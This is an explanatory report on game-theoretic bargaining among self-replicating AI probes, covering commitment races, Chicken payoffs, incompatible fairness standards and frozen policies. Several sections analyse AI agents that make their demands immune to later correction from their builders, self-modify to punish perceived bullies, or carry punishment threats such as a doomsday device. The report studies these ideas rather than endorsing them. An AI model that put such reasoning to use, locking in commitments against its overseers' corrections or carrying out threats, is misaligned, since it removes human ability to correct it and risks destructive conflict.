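# Commitment races, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements for AI seeds that launch once

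## What is a launched AI seed, and why might it be unable to renegotiate?

An AI seed is a self-replicating probe run by an AI. Its builder, which may be a person, a state, a company or another AI, launches it towards a distant star or galaxy to settle there, copy itself using local material and send the copies further. Engineers usually call these machines von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed a theory of self-reproducing machines. Nobody has built one. Most writing about them deals with propulsion or with why no alien probes have turned up in the solar system.

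A seed may also meet a counterpart, usually another builder's seed that wants the same star system. Contact is when the two can first observe and influence each other. They may divide the system, one may back down, or they may fight. The outcome depends on bargaining policies that their builders wrote long before, possibly without knowing of each other.

Two ideas for making such bargaining less dangerous come from research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that studies how conflict between powerful AI systems could cause very large harm. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, worthless to the builder, that an agent defends as it defends its real goals, so that others threaten it instead of them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. CLR's published work is about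 AI agents and their successors, not spacecraft. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), for example, starts from an AI agent that holds some asset and makes decisions on its owner's behalf. The nearest published case to a seed is an AI that locks a successor agent into a demand. Applying this work to seeds is an inference, which assumes at least that the seed's AI still follows the policy it left with and that whatever it meets can bargain.

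### From departure to onward launch

The most detailed proposal is *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg, who were then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They distinguish the replicator, the part that copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rockets and other equipment that travel with it.

A fixed launcher, such as a long line of electromagnets, accelerates the probe, because a rocket carrying fuel for both speeding up and slowing down would be enormous. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun powers the launcher. The probe then coasts, inert, and the main danger is dust. At 99% of the speed of light (0.99c), a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and only two at lower speeds. On arrival the probe brakes with its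 own rocket, and the type of rocket determines the practical speed. They choose a 35-tonne fission probe at 0.5c, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 0.8c and a 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 0.99c, each delivering a 30-gram replicator.

The replicator then lands on an asteroid or planet, unfolds its first solar collectors and starts mining. It builds machinery until it has its own launcher, then sends copies to nearly every star in the galaxy at about the same time. Two or three generations would be enough to reach almost every reachable star. The paper's title refers to the energy needed, which is about six hours of the Sun's output in the most energy-intensive case with the small replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, the paper's upper bound, the energy needed rises to between roughly 750 and 11,000 years of the Sun's output.

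Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the data for the seed's AI and its blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams. If so, mass does not really limit how elaborate a bargaining policy a builder can send.

All of this rests on two openly stated assumptions: that humans will eventually be able to reproduce anything nature does, and that any task a person can perform can be automated. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) questions whether a probe could mine local material and build a copy of itself, a stage that most accounts cover in a sentence. On Earth, the processes that concentrate ore depend on gravity, water or air, and an asteroid has almost none of these. Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making those linings takes a furnace. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a self-copying factory could produce 90–96% of its own parts and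 import the rest from home, but Marinko argues that the missing few per cent are the hardest to make, including semiconductors, precision bearings and the insulation on wires. He adds that nobody has data on how machines age beyond about 50 years, the record of the Voyager spacecraft, while he expects a voyage to take tens of thousands of years.

The ageing objection is weaker if the high speeds are attainable, since a ten-light-year trip at 0.9c takes eleven years, but it remains strong for trips between galaxies, which take millions. The objection about parts applies at any speed. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) provides evidence against it, reporting that Ellery's group has 3D-printed electric motors, potentially from materials that should exist in every star system, and has identified a way to print neural-network circuits from a similar range of materials. But these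 are only components, and Marinko is asking for a worked-out industrial process that turns raw rock into a finished machine. Readers who replied to him pointed out that asteroids contain metallic iron and carbon compounds, and that living things already copy themselves. Marinko grants that life shows physics permits replication, but this doesn't show that a machine able to launch starships can copy itself from rubble.

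So the full programme may never be possible, but the bargaining problem arises if even one autonomous craft reaches a contested system and cannot consult its builder in time.

### When the builder's corrections come too late

Saying that a seed "cannot renegotiate" can mean that its builder's corrections arrive too late, that its own policy is frozen, or that it and another seed had no chance to talk before their policies were set. These problems can occur separately and have different remedies.

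Lateness is a matter of arithmetic. Measure time in years and distance in light-years, so that light has speed 1. A seed leaves at speed *v*, and *T* years later the builder sends a correction after it by radio or laser. At time *t* after launch the seed is at distance *vt* and the signal at *t* − *T*. They meet when *vt* = *t* − *T*, that is, at *t* = *T* / (1 − *v*). For a correction sent ten years after launch:

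| Seed's speed | Years until the correction catches it | Distance from home (light-years) | Years elapsed on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.8c | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.9c | 100 | 90 | 44 |
| 0.99c | 1,000 | 990 | 141 |

If a correction is sent at light speed ten years after a seed launches at 0.99c, the seed will still be first to reach any star closer than 990 light-years. At a star 100 light-years away, the seed arrives about nine years before the message, and contact may already be over by then.

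A builder can correct a seed more easily if it stops to build industry or copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a replicating industry would take 31 years to dismantle a planet the size of Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, and an earlier probe design by the engineer Robert Freitas needed 500 years to copy itself. A signal ten years behind the seed would reach it during either stop, before any copies left. A slow seed is even easier to correct because a better ship can chase it, a point the forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes about early crewed missions. A ship that leaves 50 years after a 0.1c seed and travels at 0.5c catches up about six light-years out.

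A correction that responds to something the seed has found is much harder to deliver, because the news must reach home before anyone can send a reply. A seed that meets a counterpart 90 light-years from home waits at least 180 years for advice.

A reply sent between galaxies may never arrive, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Light leaving Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, a region that Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the affectable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, which puts roughly three galaxies a year permanently out of reach. A correction sent after the target galaxy has crossed that boundary never arrives. For a message sent unprompted, this matters only after a long delay. A seed that maintains 0.99c can itself reach only 99% as far as light, so the builder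 has roughly 165 million years before the first of the seed's possible targets is beyond a signal.

For an exchange of messages the limit is far tighter. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance light can still cover, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget *R*max. Reaching a colony at distance *R* at speed *v* uses up *R*/*v* of it, and each signal between colony and home uses up another *R*. If *n* signals are to pass, starting with the colony's first report, then

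*R*/*v* + *nR* ≤ *R*max.

The fraction of the finally settled volume in which *n* signals are possible is therefore 1/(1 + *vn*)³. If the settlement spreads faster than about 0.26c, no signal can ever reach home from more than half of that volume. A builder needs *n* = 2 to hear about a meeting and answer it, which is possible in one eighth of the volume at 0.5c and in less than 4% of it at 0.99c.

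These limits do not apply within the Milky Way and its immediate group of galaxies, which gravity holds together, and they are mild for the nearest galaxies outside it. Olson finds that about 2,770 successive signals could be exchanged with a galaxy six million light-years away, although each would take at least six million years. The limits also depend on the standard model of cosmology. Ord notes that if the dark energy causing the acceleration differs enough from what that model assumes, the number of reachable galaxies is no longer finite. Current measurements fit the standard model but do not exclude the alternatives.

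### When the seed's own policy is frozen

A frozen seed has a bargaining policy that its builder fixed at launch and that cannot change at contact, even if the builder is present. Distance alone does not freeze a seed. A seed a billion light-years from home might still think, listen to the counterpart and revise its demand, if its builder allowed it to.

A builder might freeze a seed's policy to guard against errors that may creep in over long chains of copying. Another reason is to protect the seed from forged orders. If it were built to obey any correction from home, a counterpart could send a message in the builder's name ordering it to give way. The seed could not practically check with the builder, because at 90 light-years a reply would take 180 years.

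The standard defence on Earth is a digital signature. The builder keeps a secret key, and the seed carries a matching public key with which it can check that a message was signed with the secret one. This helps, but the seed's signature scheme may be centuries old, and it has to withstand whatever mathematics and computers the counterpart has acquired since the launch. A signature also proves only that the sender holds the key. Orders would be validly signed even if they came from a rival who had conquered the builder or stolen the key, or from the builder's distant heirs, who may no longer share the builder's values (Ord lists such drift among the main risks for any civilisation that lasts this long).

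The builder can reduce the risk from forged corrections by having the seed accept some corrections, such as a new destination, and refuse any that lower its demands. But an order to lower a demand is the kind of correction that might prevent a war. This argument rests on how message authentication works in general, not on experiments with probes. If it is right, delay gives the builder a reason to freeze the seed's demands, because the longer a correction takes to arrive, the better the grounds for telling the seed to ignore it.

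A frozen policy can still contain conditions, such as a rule to share a system with any counterpart that is verifiably willing to share. But it will respond only to circumstances its builder foresaw.

### When two seeds could not talk beforehand

If two builders 1,000 light-years apart launch within 1,000 years of each other, neither can see the other's launch, or receive a message about it, before making its own. Each builder therefore has to base its policy on a guess about the other. This would be true even if both seeds were perfectly flexible and both builders had perfect control over them.

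Fast travel also gives a settled seed less warning of a newcomer. A seed launched from 99 light-years away at 0.99c arrives after 100 years, and the light from its launch arrives after 99, leaving one year to prepare. At half the speed of light, the warning would be 99 years. Ord describes the same effect for whole civilisations. One that expands at half light speed has already covered half the distance when it first becomes visible, and the warning time approaches zero as the speed of expansion approaches that of light. He adds that a patient civilisation could delay all visible activity in each galaxy and stay undetectable until it collided with another civilisation.

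The two seeds can talk when they meet. If both are flexible, they can strike a deal no matter how badly their builders guessed. If both are frozen, talking can change their behavior only in ways their policies already provide for. If only one is frozen, the flexible one has to do all the adapting, which may well mean giving way.

### Chicken, and the terms that go with it

Game theory can describe that last situation precisely. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome, which is a number measuring how much the player values that outcome. Chicken is the standard example for two parties who each want the other to back down. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the payoffs below, but its version also gives one player an extra action, Concede. Concede is strictly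 dominated, meaning that another action is better for the player whatever the opponent does, so a sensible player never uses it. Leaving it out makes the game symmetric. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

When two seeds reach the same star system, Dare can mean claiming most of it and fighting for that claim, and Swerve can mean settling for less if the other seed insists. War lowers each seed's payoff by 9. The numbers are illustrative.

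An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, and in each, one player dares and the other swerves. If the other player swerves, a player gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving; if the other player dares, it gets −9 by daring and 1 by swerving. But each player prefers the equilibrium in which it dares.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent dares. The average payoff is −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p* for daring and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* for swerving. A player is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which gives *p* = 1/6. When each side dares with probability 1/6, war breaks out one time in 36, and each side averages 8/3, or about 2.67. For a builder choosing a policy before launch, daring is the best choice if it thinks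 counterparts dare less often than one time in six, and swerving is the best choice if it thinks they dare more often.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Moving from war to (Swerve, Swerve) is one, since both sides go from −9 to 3. Moving from (Dare, Swerve) to (Swerve, Swerve) is not a Pareto improvement, because the side that dared drops from 5 to 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this makes agreement hard even for parties that can sign binding contracts. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5, and neither will accept a coin toss between the two one-sided outcomes, which is worth only 3. Each may also have reason to claim it expects 5 when it doesn't.

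A commitment is a restriction on one's own future choices that one cannot later undo, and it is credible if others have good reason to believe it. Freezing a seed is a commitment. In Chicken, a commitment can change the other player's best reply. If the row player is visibly and irrevocably bound to Dare before the column player chooses, the column player does best to swerve and take 1 rather than −9, and the row player gets 5. A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless the target concedes, and it works the same way. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so the target has little reason to believe it unless the threatener is committed. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out because the target did not concede. The equivalent in Chicken is two seeds that each launched bound to Dare before news of the other's commitment could arrive, and both get −9.

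## What is a commitment race, and why would careful agents enter one?

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Such a race can end with two seeds that both launched already bound to Dare. In the forum post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that these races happen even among agents who weigh consequences carefully. The part of his argument about commitment is much older.

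### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling asked what settles a bargain when many different deals would be better for both sides than no deal. For any such deal, at least one side would accept less if it had to, and the other side knows it, so logic alone doesn't determine the outcome. Schelling thought that tactics often do, and he was interested in the tactic of giving up one's own freedom to retreat. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

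In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just announces that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet strengthens the buyer's bargaining position by making it worse for him to pay a higher price.

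This works only if the seller can see the bet. If she can't, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. It also fails if she can find the third party and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet, or if she has made a similar bet of her own at $19,000.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to drivers. If one driver speeds up until he visibly cannot stop, the other driver's best option is to yield, as it is against a player bound to Dare in Chicken. Committing to a threat that would harm both sides can also benefit the threatener, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. The target can defend itself by committing first to not giving in. A threat can then no longer change its behaviour, and a threatener who commits anyway only ensures that both are harmed.

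Schelling also described how two commitments can collide. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. Then he supposed that people there have to bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its writer on signing, before the other side knows about it. If the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from any price in between.

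Schelling came close to describing a seed when he observed that a negotiator can commit by sending a messenger with a fixed offer, if the messenger is too far away to receive new instructions before time runs out.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo asked what happens when powerful AI systems can use these tactics freely. His argument is about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose actions based entirely on their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so if someone's malice has left it with two bad choices, it picks the less bad one.

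A consequentialist therefore gives in to a credible threat whenever giving in is less bad for it than the threatened harm. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards. An agent that expects many more threats may still refuse the first one to build a reputation that discourages the rest, but he thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or when reputation counts for too little.

He also calls consequentialists bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. If they expect to deal with other consequentialists, they expect threats to work.

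An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what a later one does. For instance, it can announce its share of a pie and leave the other side to choose between the remainder and a fight. Repeated dealings don't necessarily help. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, a result about repeated games, which shows that a wide range of arrangements can be stable if each player expects to be punished for departing from them. The agent that first commits to a threat of punishment may be able to choose the arrangement.

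Each agent then has a reason to commit as soon as possible, but it also has reasons to learn more about the world and the other agents before doing anything irreversible. Kokotajlo expects agents to balance these reasons by committing much earlier than they would if they could coordinate. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass, which makes the pot grow, or to take the larger share and end the game. Both do well if they pass for a long time. But each would rather take the larger share one turn before the other does, and if both reason this way backward from the last turn, the first player ends the game immediately.

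Agents that commit early do so in ignorance of each other, and their commitments may turn out to be incompatible.

### What "first" means

Which agent is "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose one builder commits to a demand in the year 2100, and another commits in 2300 without having heard of the first. The second builder's choice doesn't take the first's into account, so neither gives way, and the first gains nothing from committing 200 years earlier.

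Now suppose the second builder thinks hard about who else might exist and correctly predicts that the first will commit. If it cares only about consequences, it adopts a policy of settling for less. It could do so decades before the first builder acts, and the first builder would then win the race even though it commits later.

So learning about a counterpart can leave an agent worse off, because once it knows what the other side will do, it may have to yield instead of freely making its own demand. Schelling made a similar point about people who bargain by letter. The advantage may lie with a party who is known to be unable to receive messages, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worst in acausal bargaining, where parties never exchange messages but each reasons about what the other would do. An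 agent cannot bluff if others can work out its thoughts and act on them, and it has a constant incentive to commit before thinking any longer.

### How much risk the race can justify

The earlier Chicken payoffs roughly show why a careful agent might accept this. Suppose an agent can either commit to Dare now or wait and see. Let *r* be the probability that its counterpart has already committed to Dare without the agent knowing, and *s* the probability that the counterpart will have committed by the end of the wait, so *s* ≥ *r*.

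If the agent commits now, it gets −9 with probability *r*. Otherwise, assume the counterpart sees the commitment in time and swerves, which gives the agent 5. Its average payoff from committing is 5 − 14*r*. If the agent waits, it gets 1 when the counterpart turns out to have committed, which happens with probability *s*. Otherwise, assume they settle peacefully for 3 each. Its average payoff from waiting is 3 − 2*s*.

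If the counterpart will not commit during the wait, *s* equals *r*, and committing now is better whenever *r* is below 1/6 (about 17%), as before. If the counterpart is sure to commit during the wait, *s* is 1, and committing now is better whenever *r* is below 2/7 (about 29%). An agent that fears losing the race will therefore accept a considerably higher risk of war than one that doesn't. Its counterpart can do the same calculation, so it also has more reason to hurry.

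The calculation can also favour holding back. If each agent suspects that the other has already committed, *r* rises, and above 2/7 neither should commit blind. Schelling noted that knowing both sides might commit at once is itself a deterrent. Whether a race ends in a collision therefore depends on what the agents believe about each other, and they have to form those beliefs before they have much evidence. The payoffs here are illustrative, and a more destructive war would lower the thresholds.

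### Two successors that both demand 60%

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, gives a simple example of how two AIs could end up making incompatible demands in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Both AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done so, and the two demands add up to 120%.

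DiGiovanni argues that making the commitment conditional doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Each AI could have its successor demand 60% but back down if it verifies that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. However, an AI might reason that if others can see it will back down, they will exploit this by making high demands, so it should keep the unconditional commitment.

To see why careful agents would enter a commitment race, suppose that each side's payoff is the percentage of the resource it receives, that conflict is worth 0 to both, and that two yielding successors split the resource equally.

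| | Firm 60% | 60%, but yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 60%** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **60%, but yields** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is again a game of Chicken. The promise to back down protects against a firm counterpart, but it also raises the counterpart's payoff from being firm. If a side thinks the other is firm with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 60(1 − *p*) from firmness and 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) from yielding, so firmness is better when *p* is below 1/5. The counterpart can also demand more than 60%, because a successor that will take whatever is left would accept even a firm demand for 90%.

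The worry about exploitation assumes that a counterpart's demand depends on what it expects the other side to do. If an AI could be sure that its counterpart had already fixed its demand without guessing whether the AI would yield, it could promise to yield and prevent a war without encouraging a higher demand. But a counterpart that cannot observe a promise may still guess that agents of this kind tend to make one. An AI that wants to discourage high demands then has to be the kind of agent that others expect to stand firm, which gives it a reason to refuse the promise even when nobody can observe it.

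Schelling noticed the same difficulty in threats between people. After a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment to carry it out, but they disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. And if the target can see that the threatener has prepared a way out in advance, the target has less reason to believe the threat.

### Two agents that both mean to be fair

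In the 60% example, both sides want more than half, but Kokotajlo gives another example in which neither side has to be greedy. Two advanced AIs think for a while about commitment races, and each then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Each counts demanding more than a fair share as bullying, but they have slightly different ideas of what is fair. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

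The two standards he mentions, the Nash bargaining solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, are well-known rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. They give the same answer in many simple cases, but it's easy to construct one in which they differ.

Suppose two parties are dividing ten units of some resource. Each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it, but the second party can use only five. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for their payoffs. The possible agreements are those with

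*u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 10 and *u*₂ ≤ 5,

where neither payoff is negative, and conflict gives each of them 0.

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over conflict. If they use all ten units, the product is (10 − *u*₂) × *u*₂, which is largest at *u*₂ = 5. This is exactly the second party's limit, so the Nash solution is (5, 5).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the parties the largest possible gains that are proportional to the most each could get. Those maximums are 10 for the first party and 5 for the second, so the gains are in the ratio 2 to 1. With *u*₁ = 2*u*₂ and *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 10, the solution is about (6.67, 3.33).

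There is a reasonable case for each rule. If the second party could use all ten units, both rules would give (5, 5). The limit rules out only agreements that give the second party more than five. On Nash's view, removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the outcome, but Kalai–Smorodinsky holds that it should change here because the limit halves the most the second party could get.

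Now suppose the first party has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and the second to the Nash standard. The first claims 6.67 and the second claims 5, for a total of 11.67 when only 10 is available. Each claims no more than its own standard allows, but by the other's standard it is demanding 1.67 too much and deserves punishment. If they fight, both get 0 or less, although every division between (5, 5) and (6.67, 3.33) would have given each of them at least 3.33.

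If the standards are swapped, the claims are 5 and 3.33, which leaves 1.67 unclaimed. So in this example, two agents with different standards of fairness make incompatible claims only when each holds the standard that favours it. Agents that lean even slightly towards the more favourable of two respectable standards would tend to end up in that position.

If the agents could still change their minds when they met, they could compare standards and look for a compromise. But each has already committed itself to treating the other's standard as bullying. DiGiovanni also doubts that intelligence alone will remove such disagreements, and writes that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split what they are negotiating over.

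### Objections

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that threats and costly fights will be as rare among AIs as they are among humans today, where they are fairly rare. Humans can seldom bind themselves at will, but an AI could do so by altering its code, and he expects AIs to find it much easier to convince others that they have. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment credible. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than humans. Others may care little about their reputation, perhaps because they don't expect to live among powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. Finally, humans do sometimes carry out brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially where no government rules over them, and he wants AIs to do better than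 that.

The reasons about code and credibility matter most, and the one about credibility is less secure. An AI may well be able to rewrite itself, but a counterpart also needs good reason to believe that the new code is actually running. Schelling observed in 1956 that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make commitments, and that most available ways are ambiguous or unsure. That ambiguity may be one reason humans so often manage to back down. If commitments between AIs turn out to be just as vague, the comparison with humans is more reassuring than Kokotajlo allows. DiGiovanni claims only that AIs might be able to commit credibly, for instance by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit.

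Another objection is that no highly capable agent would make such foolish commitments, since even a human can see where they lead. Kokotajlo replies that agents have an incentive to commit early, when they may not yet be as wise as humans in all the relevant ways, and that even an agent wiser than humans could make mistakes nobody has anticipated. Being highly intelligent by the time it meets another agent doesn't help if it can't undo a commitment it made much earlier. Some decision theorists believe an agent could foresee the trap at the start and reason its way out, and Kokotajlo's reply doesn't rule this out.

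Kokotajlo also says we shouldn't count on an AI that is foolish enough to accept an argument for committing at once to fall for other bad arguments for haste and so never become capable enough to do much harm, though he says it would be nice if that happened. The calculation with Chicken payoffs gives some support to his caution, because an agent could commit early without making any mistake in reasoning, given what it believed.

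### How sure Kokotajlo is

Kokotajlo described the post's claims as strong but "vaguely stated and weakly held". He later added that the post had so far stood the test of time, and in September 2020 that he thought this was one of the most important things to be thinking about. He argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he doesn't claim they will happen by default. He concludes that this might be a big problem, especially if acausal trade turns out to be real, but he isn't certain. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be even more important than giving AIs the right values, since an AI with good values could still end up fighting every other value system it meets.

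## What changes when the commitment is launched into space?

A commitment wins concessions only from a counterpart that can still adapt to it. A builder launching a seed can't be sure the seed will meet such a counterpart, because the other side may have been launched centuries earlier with its own policy frozen. It could then see the seed's commitment and still be unable to swerve. If both seeds are bound to Dare, they fight, and neither had any chance of winning a concession from the other.

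The model below is an inference from Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* and the Chicken payoffs given earlier. It assumes that each meeting is a single game of Chicken, that each seed can verify the other's policy when they meet, and that a counterpart that can respond chooses its best reply.

### When locking in Dare pays

Suppose a builder has to freeze its seed's policy at launch and can choose only Dare or Swerve. Let *r* now be the share of counterparts that can still respond at contact. These swerve against a locked Dare and dare against a locked Swerve. The remaining 1 − *r* are frozen, and a share *q* of them dare.

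Against a responsive counterpart, a locked Dare earns 5 and a locked Swerve earns 1. Against a frozen one, the earlier averages apply: 5 − 14*q* for Dare and 3 − 2*q* for Swerve. Over all counterparts the averages are

Dare: 5*r* + (1 − *r*)(5 − 14*q*)

Swerve: *r* + (1 − *r*)(3 − 2*q*)

Subtracting the second from the first, Dare is the better lock-in when

4*r* + (1 − *r*)(2 − 12*q*) > 0.

The term 4*r* is the gain from daring against counterparts that can respond. The rest of the expression is a gamble on what the frozen ones happen to carry. If no counterpart can respond, *r* is 0 and Dare is better only when *q* is below 1/6, as in ordinary Chicken. If half can respond, Dare is better whenever *q* is below 1/2. If every frozen counterpart dares, Dare is still better once *r* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

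These thresholds depend heavily on how bad a war would be. Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* summarizes a talk in which Sandberg argued that mutually assured destruction does not work at large enough scales. If so, a seed that fights may lose the contested system while its builder's other holdings stay out of the enemy's reach, and the payoff from war may be closer to 0 than to −9. A war that spread along both lineages would be far worse than −9. The table gives the highest *q* at which locking in Dare beats locking in Swerve, for three war payoffs.

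| Share that can respond (*r*) | War pays 0 | War pays −9 | War pays −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.25 | any *q* | 28% | 3% |
| 0.5 | any *q* | 50% | 6% |
| 0.75 | any *q* | any *q* | 14% |

Wars with small losses are also dangerous, because if a seed that fights loses only the contested system, its builder can rationally lock in Dare even while expecting most frozen counterparts to have done the same.

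### What freezing gains over deciding at contact

A builder may have a third option, which is to let the seed read the counterpart's policy at contact and reply to it. Such a flexible seed gets 1 from a frozen Dare and 5 from a frozen Swerve. Suppose that two flexible seeds share the system for 3 each. The flexible seed's average is then 3*r* + (1 − *r*)(5 − 4*q*), and a locked Dare does better than this only when

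2*r* − 10*q*(1 − *r*) > 0.

When *r* is 0, every seed is frozen and the left side can't be positive, so freezing another seed on Dare gains nothing and risks a war at every meeting. When *r* is 0.5, freezing a seed on Dare is worthwhile only if *q* is below 1/5. The limit was 1/2 when Swerve was the only alternative. A seed frozen on Swerve never does better than a flexible one.

The incentive to freeze a seed on Dare returns as soon as other builders respond. Suppose every builder chooses between a flexible seed and one frozen on Dare. A frozen Dare earns more as more builders choose flexibility. The two choices do equally well when one builder in six freezes its seed, and then one meeting in 36 ends in war. These numbers match the mixed equilibrium of Chicken because flexibility takes the place of Swerve.

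The comparison also overstates the value of flexibility, because the payoffs leave out forged orders and other tampering. A builder who fears tampering more than war might freeze its seed even when *r* is close to 0.

### What a frozen seed might carry

"Dare" covers several different policies. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which counts negotiations over norms for space settlement as bargaining, separates what an agent demands from what it will do if bargaining fails. The agent might then leave the resource alone or start a conflict. A seed locked into demanding 60% of every system is dangerous only if its policy is also to fight when bargaining fails.

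Three policies seem likely enough to compare. A seed with a fixed demand insists on 60% and fights for that share, but does no further harm. A seed that punishes refusal also insists on 60%, but responds to refusal with damage that is useful only as a threat, such as wrecking the system. A seed that never yields claims half, makes no threats, and will not take less, whatever the counterpart threatens. Each does well against a flexible counterpart, which takes the remaining 40% or 50%. When both seeds are frozen, the outcomes are as follows.

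| | Fixed demand (60%) | Punishes refusal (60%) | Never yields (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed demand (60%)** | Fight over the overlap | One executed threat | Fight over the overlap |
| **Punishes refusal (60%)** | One executed threat | Two executed threats | One executed threat |
| **Never yields (50%)** | Fight over the overlap | One executed threat | Equal split |

Every pair that includes a punisher ends with a threat being carried out, because no frozen counterpart here can give the punisher its 60%. A refusal to yield deters a threat only if the threatener learns of it in time, so it offers no protection after launch.

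A modest demand does not protect an AI much from another's threat either. In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands 50% no matter what, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. If both AIs had threatened punishment but demanded only 50%, they would have agreed on an even split and punished no one. So a builder that insists on putting a punishment in its seed can still lower the risk by making the seed demand less.

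The equal split in the last cell depends on both seeds measuring half the same way. If one counts planets and the other counts usable energy, two seeds that never yield can end up in the position of Kokotajlo's two fair-minded AIs.

A frozen policy can also have conditions. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights over any disagreement. A seed frozen on this rule can settle at half each with a copy of itself. It still fights a seed frozen on a demand for 60%, and it takes everything from a counterpart that it can prove would give in, which gives that counterpart's builder a reason to make it less flexible.

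Punishing refusal need not be malicious. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because the owner could burn up its resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a net loss. Only an invader with goals other than resources would then attack. This is a good argument for peace between two parties that can deliberate, but it depends on the invader weighing the loss when it arrives, which a frozen seed doesn't do. If the owner is also frozen, with a rule to burn what it cannot hold, the system's resources are destroyed.

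### One draw or a thousand

So far this report has treated each meeting as an isolated event. But a seed copies itself, and *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a blog essay on expanding alien civilisations, predicts that they will come into direct conflict along their borders. The same two lineages would then meet many times.

Suppose two lineages meet in 1,000 systems, and each dares with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium. If every seed draws separately at each meeting, each meeting has a 1 in 36 chance of war. On average about 28 meetings end in war, and the chance that none does is less than one in a trillion. If each lineage instead draws once, before its first copy, and all copies inherit the result, then all 1,000 meetings end the same way. Both lineages swerve with probability 25/36, one dares and the other swerves with probability 10/36, and both dare, causing war in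 every system, with probability 1/36.

The expected number of wars is about 28 whether each lineage draws once for all its meetings or afresh at each one, but a single draw can lead to war at every meeting. A builder that adds up payoffs across systems has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but one that cares about the survival of its lineage, or about avoiding a war on that scale, has a strong reason to prefer fresh draws. An intermediate arrangement is for each lineage to draw once per region. With ten regions of 100 meetings, the chance of no war anywhere is about 75%, and otherwise at least 100 systems are lost.

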